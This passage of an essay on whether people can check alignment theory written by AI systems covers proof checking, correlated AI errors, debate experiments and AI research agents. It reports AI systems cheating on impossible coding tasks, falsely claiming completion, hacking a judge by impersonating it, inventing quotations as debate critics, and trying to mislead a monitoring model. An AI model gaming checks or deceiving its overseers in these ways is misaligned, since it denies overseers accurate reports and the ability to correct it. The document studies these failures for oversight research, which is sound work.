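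## Whether people can check alignment theory done by AI

An AI doing alignment research can get the theory wrong even if it has no hidden goal, either through an honest mistake or because its training taught it to write whatever reviewers like. Its theory is then useful only if somebody can tell the good results from the bad ones. Some claims in alignment theory are among the easiest in science to check, and others are among the hardest.

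### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. For example, someone could judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics. Most people can't follow the physics, so they ask who wrote the book and whether other physicists reviewed it.

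People usually combine the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is judging the story, but also assuming that the suspect couldn't invent such a good one. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss ones the programmer hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the programmer is honest.

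If an AI doing alignment research isn't scheming, reviewers have to find mistakes but not sabotage, which is much easier. They still can't trust the AI as they would a colleague, because it may have learned to aim for a good rating rather than the right answer. Process-focused evaluation would have to detect this, with tests like those Carlsmith proposes. If that evaluation worked well enough, people could rely on the theory without following every argument.

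*Automation collapse* points out a problem with relying too heavily on this. It considers a plan in which one AI system, the controller, trains other systems. People could trust the results if they understood afterwards what the controller had done and why the trained systems were safe. Otherwise, they would need a good reason to trust the whole arrangement, including the controller and the scoring method. But anyone with such a reason would already know how to build a highly capable, safe AI system, which is what they wanted the AI to work out.

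This objection is strongest when people can't judge the work at all. If they can judge part of it, they need less confidence in the process that produced it. Carlsmith's argument also requires only that AI do research as well as the best human experts, and that research should be easier to judge than the work of a superintelligence.

### What a proof settles

Suppose an AI doing alignment research produces a theorem that the honest side will win at least 99% of debates if judges make random errors on at most 5% of questions and training continues until neither debater can improve. This theorem is invented, but it resembles the kind of guarantee UK AISI hopes for.

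If the AI has written the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Apart from rare bugs in the checker, a proof that passes is correct, so reviewers can evaluate the output without following the proof or trusting whoever wrote it.

If the proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, experts have to read it. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging whether mathematics is correct, even without a computer. But expert review is slow, and current models sometimes write convincing proofs of false statements. Reviewers can ask the AI to translate its proof into Lean, so that they only have to read the statement of the theorem.

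The theorem's statement needs careful reading. Suppose the AI has defined an honest debater as one who never says anything the judge would reject. The proof might be flawless, but the theorem would be about debaters who repeat the judge's existing beliefs. A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the computer will still accept the proof. Reviewers can catch some of these faults by trying the definitions on simple cases, but they have to know what they wanted the theorem to show.

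The hardest question is whether the theorem applies to a real system. The theorem assumes that training continues until neither debater can improve, but developers stop when they run out of time or money, which may be long before then. It also assumes that judges' errors are random, which may not be true. A proof can't settle whether its own assumptions hold in practice, so reviewers need experiments and judgement. If nobody has built the system yet, they can only experiment on weaker ones.

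Machine checking therefore settles only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions and definitions. This still helps reviewers a great deal, because they can spend all their time on the assumptions and definitions themselves. But it could also shift mistakes there, where they are harder to see, because an AI rewarded for proving theorems has a reason to choose assumptions that make the proofs easy. For the same reason, AI success in mathematics is stronger evidence of how well AI systems can prove alignment theorems than of whether those theorems will be useful.

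### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, all at UK AISI, make the most detailed case for worrying about such mistakes in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automated research could convince developers that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Their argument covers experiments as well as theory:

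1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Nobody can safely measure this by letting an advanced system loose. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the real system.
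3. They also have to combine many uncertain results, some of which may be wrong for the same reason.
4. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks. People will therefore make errors without noticing, and so will AI systems that learn from human judgements.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, developers might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

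Human researchers face all of this too. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors would be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't. An AI might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could reveal the test to the model taking it. A reviewer might never think to check for that.
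- AI researchers share network weights, training methods and data, so the same error is likely to appear in many papers.
- They produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each paper and more trouble seeing how the papers depend on one another.
- A solution for superintelligence may rely on concepts or arguments that no person can follow.

Machine-checked proof partly answers several of these points. A proof assistant checks an argument's logic regardless of how convincing it looks, and is as reliable on a strange or very long proof as on a familiar one. It could even verify a proof that no person understands, provided that people understand the theorem. Machine checking doesn't help if people can't follow the definitions, or if a hundred theorems share a false assumption about training.

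Developers' own tests have found behaviour like the cheating and overselling that Greenblatt describes. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. But the testers knew these tasks were impossible, so they could easily recognise a false claim of success. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They plausibly predict that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones, but they don't directly compare the two.

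They also worry about AI systems starting to design the measures of success. At present, people choose most of the metrics and AI systems try to improve the scores. If an AI proposed a metric with a hidden flaw, every later project that used it would inherit the flaw. In alignment theory, a bad definition could do the same damage, because other researchers may build on it for years without checking whether it was right.

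### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues use an imagined example to show how evidence can mislead even when no single paper contains a mistake. Ten AI-written papers each give some reason to think that the next system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The example has no figures, but a simple calculation with invented ones shows how much the shared theory can matter.

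Suppose reviewers start at even odds that the system is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest system always passes and a schemer passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds. If the tests are independent, the odds after ten passes are 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that every system passes if it is. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is:

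0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

An honest system is still certain to pass, so the odds of scheming are about 0.101 to 1, which is a probability of 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. Reviewers who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help. After a hundred passes, the probability of scheming would still be about 9%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. A single study that lowered that chance from 10% to 1% would reduce the probability of scheming to about 1%, so it would be far more useful to a funder than another ninety papers.

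Real connections between papers are harder to identify than this one. AI researchers may have picked up the same bias from training, human reviewers may share a blind spot, or the whole field may rely on a mistaken concept. A group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem related. The connections can also change. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. People could ask an AI to pick out the few most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice.

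*SLMJury* (2026) gives some evidence of how strongly AI errors can overlap. It tested small language models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three, deciding by majority vote, was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges as good as the best one would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent. The panel gained almost nothing because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Agreement among several AI reviewers may therefore be little better than the opinion of one. This doesn't show that AI judges are worse than humans in this respect, since human judges would probably share some mistakes on difficult questions too.

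### Claims that nobody can safely test

Most fields can find such shared mistakes by trying things out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* explains why alignment may not be able to do this. More direct tests are often less safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

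Developers have many fairly direct and safe ways to test work on AI capabilities. For example, they can let a system trade with virtual money, then with a small amount of real money. Good research ideas are hard to identify in advance, but they eventually raise benchmark scores.

The direct test of alignment research is to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safe alternatives include asking people whether the research looks good, but this may reward research for looking good rather than for being correct. If capabilities research continues to have better feedback as AI systems improve one another, it might move faster than alignment research, and automated alignment could fail even though the problem has a solution.

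People can check a proof or look for a counterexample without deploying anything, but they can't safely test whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a superintelligence. They can test the assumptions on weaker systems, though how much they learn depends on how smoothly AI systems change as they become more capable. One commenter on the note found the record encouraging, since AI progress has been rapid but continuous and the gaps between models are getting smaller. Testing in small steps makes each comparison safer, but it may not reveal a problem that appears only once a system is capable enough to recognise and exploit its judges' mistakes.

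Another commenter considered dividing the checking among experts. A leading mathematician could vouch for the proofs and engineers for the design of the system, but the commenter "wouldn't bet the world on it". Each expert might approve their own part while nobody noticed that the theorem described a different system from the one the engineers had built. The officials and executives who had to decide might not understand any of the parts. The commenter compared them to American army officers who, during the development of the atomic bomb, had to take the physicists' word that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

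### Why people might still manage

The usual reply is that checking work is easier than inventing it. Leike, Paulson and Kosoy have all made some form of this argument. In alignment theory, it is clearly true of proofs and counterexamples. An AI could search for plausible stories in which a method fails, and people would only have to judge the ones it found.

But people also need to know how much to trust a method when an AI critic finds no flaw in it. Suppose half of all proposed methods have a fatal flaw, and the critic finds 90% of the flaws that exist. If it reports none, the chance that a method is flawed falls from 50% to about 9%. If the critic finds only 20% of flaws, the chance falls only to about 44%. Reviewers therefore need evidence of how reliably the critic finds flaws. They can plant flaws and count how many it finds, although the flaws people think to plant may be easier to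 find than the ones that matter.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other fields share this problem. Biologists and economists also interpret ambiguous results, and companies want AI systems to do work that is hard to grade, such as designing products or finding cancer treatments. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to learn how to evaluate such work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods.

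He also sees limits to this comfort. A misleading result in capabilities research may waste a training run, but a flaw in the argument that a system is safe could lead to a catastrophe. Developers may also automate AI research before the rest of science, and their systems could be much more dangerous by the time they turn to other fields. Experiments and proofs, which other sciences rely on, give conceptual research little help, and even neuroscientists and theoretical physicists struggle where that help is weak.

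The history of science supports both sides. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, for which they had no good evidence. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show how badly expert judgement can go wrong, but physicists also corrected their mistake. They had eighteen years between the experiment and Einstein's theory, though, and the delay didn't risk disaster.

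### What experiments on debate have found

People could also get help with judging. Most of the newest experiments on scalable oversight study debate. If debate works, developers could use the judge's decisions to train AIs to do research on questions that people can't answer unaided.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate stops a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that rewarded it. They kept the known correct answers out of this training so that they could measure how far the judge's judgments drifted from them.

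Without debate, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to sound authoritative and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. The team then trained the same model to act as a critic too, and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

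The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more for alignment theory because, without known answers, nobody could tell when a model had started to get worse and training should stop.

The critic learned to cheat as well. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe, so the team had to limit their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. A second round, in which the solver could reply, partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit is a crude restriction, and explaining why a definition is subtly wrong might take more than 150 words.

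Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others had a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers.

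| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate made judges more accurate, but hearing from a single adviser did not. A person who reads one AI's alignment paper is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The gain from debate may partly reflect a bad start, because those judges began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Even after reading the debate, individual judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample.

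AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. If AI systems produce thousands of papers, people will need AI judges for most of them, so these results are a greater concern than the human judges' modest scores. Stronger AI judges might do better, but in the most important case the judge will be weaker than the system it is judging.

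Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved judgements towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

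The experiment probably made manipulation look somewhat more effective than it would be in a real debate. The team kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. It also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy the other side had just used. However, the debaters had not trained against human judges, and a model trained that way might find much better tricks.

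The invented theorem assumed that judges make random errors, but Liu and colleagues found errors that a debater can cause by choosing its style. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues have shown in theory that systematic errors of this kind could let a dishonest debater win. The theorem would therefore not apply to these judges, even if a computer verified every step of its proof.

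### Why existing methods do not yet suffice

Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without further training helped only when the system criticising an answer was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also describe an earlier comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

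Bowkis and colleagues raise two problems that stronger debaters alone would not solve. One of them, Irving, was among the researchers who first proposed debate, so the criticism does not come from people who dismiss the idea. Scalable oversight methods usually break a hard question into easier ones and assume that a person can answer each correctly. In alignment, some of these smaller questions are still matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Experts may disagree on the answers, and a wrong one could undermine the whole assessment. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

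The other problem is combining the answers. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows logically from the parts. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that may depend on one another, as with the ten papers, and no existing method does this well.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a different approach, in which people accept a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks. Each check has a known limit on its chance of letting a false claim through. If three independent checks each miss a false claim 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the checks tend to miss the same false claims, the figure could be as high as 10%. Somebody also has to work out the limit for each check, which is much easier when checking a calculation than when checking whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real system.

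Developers might instead train AI researchers on questions people can grade and hope that they do equally well on the rest. For example, an AI could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and its developers could then ask it to design a better test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, learning to predict them may teach the AI the wrong lesson. To find out, developers would have to judge the new test, which is the task they couldn't grade. They could avoid this problem with a theory that reliably predicted how training carries over to new tasks, but nobody has one yet.

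Researchers can still measure how often mistakes get past reviewers. Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions with known answers. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to look for them. A funder considering leaving theory to AI would learn more from the share of errors the second team missed than from another benchmark of how well AI systems prove theorems.

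## What AI researchers have achieved so far in alignment and mathematics

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher. In one, it did better than experienced people at fixing well-known alignment failures. In the other, it wrote two papers on open research questions, but the experts who judged them rejected both. Neither study covered worst-case theory. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems have begun to solve problems that had been open for decades.

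### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve. A run then went through these steps:

1. Four AI agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
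2. Five other agents worked on the failure in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.
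5. The agents shared their scores and code, and kept going for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score is 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't ignore a benchmark they found difficult. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

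The agents made progress on all ten failures. Each time, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Automated audits also showed an improvement in almost every case. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because agents with only one benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to others.

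The training also had a harmful side effect that these scores don't measure. According to Anthropic, the small models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The team did check for lost ability, but its check allowed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Running several AI researchers in parallel is a slightly older idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Wen and colleagues, in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. This problem stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents improved on people's results in a limited comparison. A program could again score every attempt.

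### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented them and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

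This comparison favours the agents. They could revise their ideas many times, while the people never saw how theirs scored and so couldn't improve them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability, which is unsurprising for untested first attempts. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would look about 8 points better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

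An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, about 37 times as much. The saving on a whole project could be larger or smaller than that. Five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the processors, and produced about 150 methods with scores. A researcher who took the full eight hours cost $1,200 for one idea. The $960 also does not include the work people did to choose the benchmarks and check them by hand. In theoretical research, where choosing a good test can be most of the work, the saving would be much smaller.

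One result counts against funding theory as preparation. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Nesov would have expected the human direction to help. However, all the agents relied heavily on literature written by people. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach. When the team removed the literature review in a single test run, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People had also already chosen the failure to work on and the benchmarks, which are most of what a research agenda would decide. The experiment suggests that an expert's hint adds little once the goal is precise, but it does not show how much people contribute by making the goal precise.

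Anthropic found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. The rate is far below what Greenblatt saw in his own work, perhaps because the hidden tests and the monitor left the agents little to gain by cheating.

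In a further trial, the team let Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. Of the trials in these studies, this one came closest to the plan of having one model align the next. But the score covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic also warns that new kinds of failure will have no benchmark at first, and that some may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each attempt far slower.

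### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents could do research when no program could score the answer. They gave an agent questions from two research teams whose papers were not yet public, so that it could not look up the findings. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. An author of each paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

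The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People only had to fix one bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

But reviewers judged the papers poor, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the original teams', but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". This mistake would be especially damaging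 in worst-case theory, because the theorist has to know whether a method has no counterexample or whether nobody has looked hard enough for one.

The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. In fifteen rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

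Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. The faults were visible to an expert, unlike the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. One agent also found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, although training on the harmful answers themselves can. The reviewers thought this was of some interest, and it is a small experimental finding about alignment that an AI made largely by itself.

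Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and each reviewer had spent months on a different approach to the same question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, so they were not unique to one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

The two studies differ in many ways, but feedback probably explains most of the contrast between them. Chen and colleagues' agents received a trustworthy score after every half-hour of training, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, even though experts had given them a good question.

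### From Erdős problems to 722 manuscripts

Mathematics also gives an AI system a clear test, because a proof either works or it doesn't. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts it among the significant contributions that AI systems have made to mathematics on their own. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. That is about $200 each, but OpenAI had selected the ten, so a typical success may cost much more once failures are included.

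*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark from Epoch, avoids this selection by using a fixed set of 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom chose them as the hardest and most interesting of 652 open Erdős problems, and all 68 were open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean so that a computer can check it. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems tested, solved two problems (3%).

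By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The total of 17 is not directly comparable with the earlier total of two, because that release came from a different model and did not follow the benchmark's rules. Still, 17 is a quarter of the list, which a specialist had picked for its difficulty less than three months earlier.

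OpenAI's release on 6 October consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

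Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more and said it had found the problems in an internal audit. The withdrawals are a small example of several AI papers failing together because of a shared mistake. This mistake was found within a day, but a false assumption about how an AI system behaves is much less likely to be found so quickly.

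About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about proofs without a Lean version.

Even a correct paper may be of little use to readers if they can't understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Such a proof could be enough for an alignment theorist who only wants to know that a theorem is true, but not for one who needs to see which assumptions the proof depends on.

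### When a correct proof may not answer the question

In September OpenAI published one of its most famous results, a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Lean accepted the formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that this proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's acceptance of the code therefore doesn't establish that the argument in the paper is correct.

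OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on this problem and the other prize problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A funder should therefore not assume that every hard theorem will cost a few hundred dollars.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a larger claim, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning its mathematics is sound, and that it has a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists assessed the claim. Lean had checked the logic, so they concentrated on whether the formal version, about a million lines of code, stated the right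 problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagreed almost immediately. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes certain other properties. He argues that OpenAI proved exactly this weak form. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he objects to a related result that OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. The theory in that result has no Higgs field, so he considers it unrelated to the Standard Model.

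Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's announcement, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone". But Woit's objection could hold even if the proof has no errors. If he is right, the theorem is not the one the prize requires, even though a computer verified every step of the proof and five experts examined the statement.

An AI could make the same kind of mistake in alignment theory, where it would be harder to expose. Woit could make his case within a day because experts had already written down what would not count as a solution, and alignment theorists rarely have a document like that to cite.

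### Solving a problem and deciding which one matters

In most of these successes, people had already decided what was worth solving. Bloom chose the benchmark's conjectures, took most of their formal statements from an existing library, and personally checked the machine-formalised ones. Chen and colleagues chose the failures and the tests. The mathematician Terence Tao expects this division of labour to continue. Willison (2026) quotes a description of Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which people do the creative work and AI systems do most of the technical work.

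If alignment theory were a list of precise conjectures, AI systems could plausibly start on it now. The theory of debate draws on complexity theory, and OpenAI recently claimed several major results in that field. A theorist who could state exactly what a debater and a judge can do might get a proof or a counterexample within hours. But this is an inference from mathematics, since the experiments by Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues include no AI-made theorem about alignment.

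Kirgis and colleagues' agents show that giving an AI a question isn't always enough. "How can we detect that the data have changed?" is clear, but it leaves the agent to decide which data make a fair test and how many failures justify giving up. "Find rules under which honesty wins a debate" leaves even more open, since an AI could satisfy it by assuming a judge who is never fooled.

### Why AI may soon choose problems well

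AI has repeatedly exceeded skeptics' expectations in mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that, according to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher within 2026 alone. Top researchers are good at choosing problems as well as solving them, so it would be surprising if AI remained bad at choosing them for long.

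AI may already be posing its own mathematical questions. Some of the questions that OpenAI's model answered were so specific, or ran so strongly against expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. According to Infobae, the mathematicians suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

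Developers could also plausibly train the skill by rewarding a model for work that AI reviewers approve of, much as they now reward correct proofs, provided the reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers recognised bad research that the agents went on producing. A reviewer can also steer agents away from obvious methods. When Anthropic's agents could submit only methods that a judge model rated as novel, the novelty rating of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. That method did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in the audit.

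Worst-case theory might even suit this kind of training. An AI could generate thousands of definitions, search for bad cases that each one fails to rule out, and keep the definitions for which it finds none. It could develop something like good taste through this trial and error.

These arguments make it reasonable to expect progress within a two-year grant, but they are weaker for alignment than for mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave it too much weight. Mathematicians can recognize a good question when its answer connects two fields or leads to further theorems. A statement in alignment theory must also describe systems that developers will actually build. A model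 could learn to ask beautiful mathematical questions without getting better at describing such systems, and someone would still have to judge which bad cases are plausible when searching for definitions.

A funder could find out fairly cheaply how well AI can now do alignment theory. Kirgis and colleagues' method needs only a piece of unpublished research, an agent with a few thousand dollars to spend, and an author of the research who is willing to grade the result. Theorists with unpublished work on debate or latent knowledge could give an AI the vague question they started from, withhold the precise version they arrived at, and see whether the AI comes up with an equally good one.

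## Problem statements and success criteria written by people for AI researchers

Before an AI researcher can produce useful theory, someone has to say what would count as an answer. Mathematicians can often hand over a conjecture that somebody wrote down years ago. Alignment theorists usually start with a worry, such as that a system might know something important and not tell anyone. To turn that worry into a problem an AI could work on, they would have to write down six things:

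- the concern in ordinary words;
- a formal model, meaning a simplified mathematical description of the AI system and the people overseeing it;
- the assumptions a solver may rely on;
- a success criterion, the test for accepting or rejecting a solution;
- known false solutions, with the reason each one fails;
- a test of whether the formal claim still captures the concern.

A human theorist who shares the concern behind a problem can work from a less complete problem statement and success criterion. If she finds a trivial solution that meets the criterion, she will probably see that it misses the point and fix the question. An AI that was rewarded in training for satisfying criteria may just submit the trivial solution.

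### The guarded diamond

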